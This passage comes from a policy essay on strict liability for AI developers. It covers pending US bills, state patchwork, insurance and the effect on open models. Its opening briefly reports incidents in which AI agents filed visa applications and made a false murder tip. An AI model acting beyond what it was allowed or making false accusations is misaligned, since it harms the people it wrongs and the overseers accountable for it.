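Strict liability returned to American debate after the Hugging Face attack. Porcaro's article appeared in July, eight days after OpenAI announced the incident. On 13 October, days after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications and false murder tip, Kahn reported in Fortune that support for strict liability was growing (*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, 2026). By then, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were privately planning for the political reaction to a major AI disaster. In November, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in The Conversation that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue (*The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, 2026).

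Kahn's article lists several drawbacks of strict liability, including that it might not work and that it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for what other companies do with its model may prefer to build the products itself, so that it controls the safeguards and keeps the profit.

Several bills would change the rules, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles. The proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would set a negligence standard, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, under which developers have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users but not to bystanders. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that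 senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models.

Differences between states' rules are also a concern. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that a patchwork of state rules would hurt smaller developers most and thinks the norms of AI are too new for courts to apply existing tort law. The worry about small companies is reasonable, since they would find a large insurance premium hardest to pay. But a small company with an equally dangerous model can cause as large a disaster as a big one, and it is more likely to be the judgment-proof company in the table.

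### Open models

Kahn's article also warns that strict liability could curtail open models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it, stop a criminal from removing its safeguards or withdraw it after an accident. If the developer had to pay for whatever strangers did with the model, it would face an endless risk that it couldn't control. Few insurers would cover that risk, and some developers would stop releasing open models. That would hurt researchers who study these models and companies that use them to defend their own networks.

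Strict liability might also encourage a developer to release its model openly, the riskier choice, because nobody could trace the harm back to it. Ramakrishnan observes that the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a company that hosts its model keeps logs. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold an open model's developer liable even for a modified version. He doesn't think liability could extend to more indirect effects, as when one company's open release helps its rivals catch up and causes a leading lab to rush.

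The July forum post proposes making whoever runs the model liable. A reader warned that this would create an enormous incentive to publish the riskiest models, since developers would no longer answer for them. The author thought the rule might hurt open models instead, because a business would rather pay Anthropic to carry the risk than run a free model and bear it itself. Both effects seem likely, the first on developers and the second on respectable businesses. Criminals would be unaffected, and they rarely have the money to compensate anyone.

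Courts would also struggle to collect from foreign developers, and Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. A strict American rule could lead careful American developers to stop releasing open models while such models stayed available from companies beyond its reach. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence is more persuasive for open models than for hosted ones, because a court could compare the danger an open release added with the danger from what was already available. For the most dangerous abilities, where one release could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, a regulator would have to make that comparison before the developer publishes the model.
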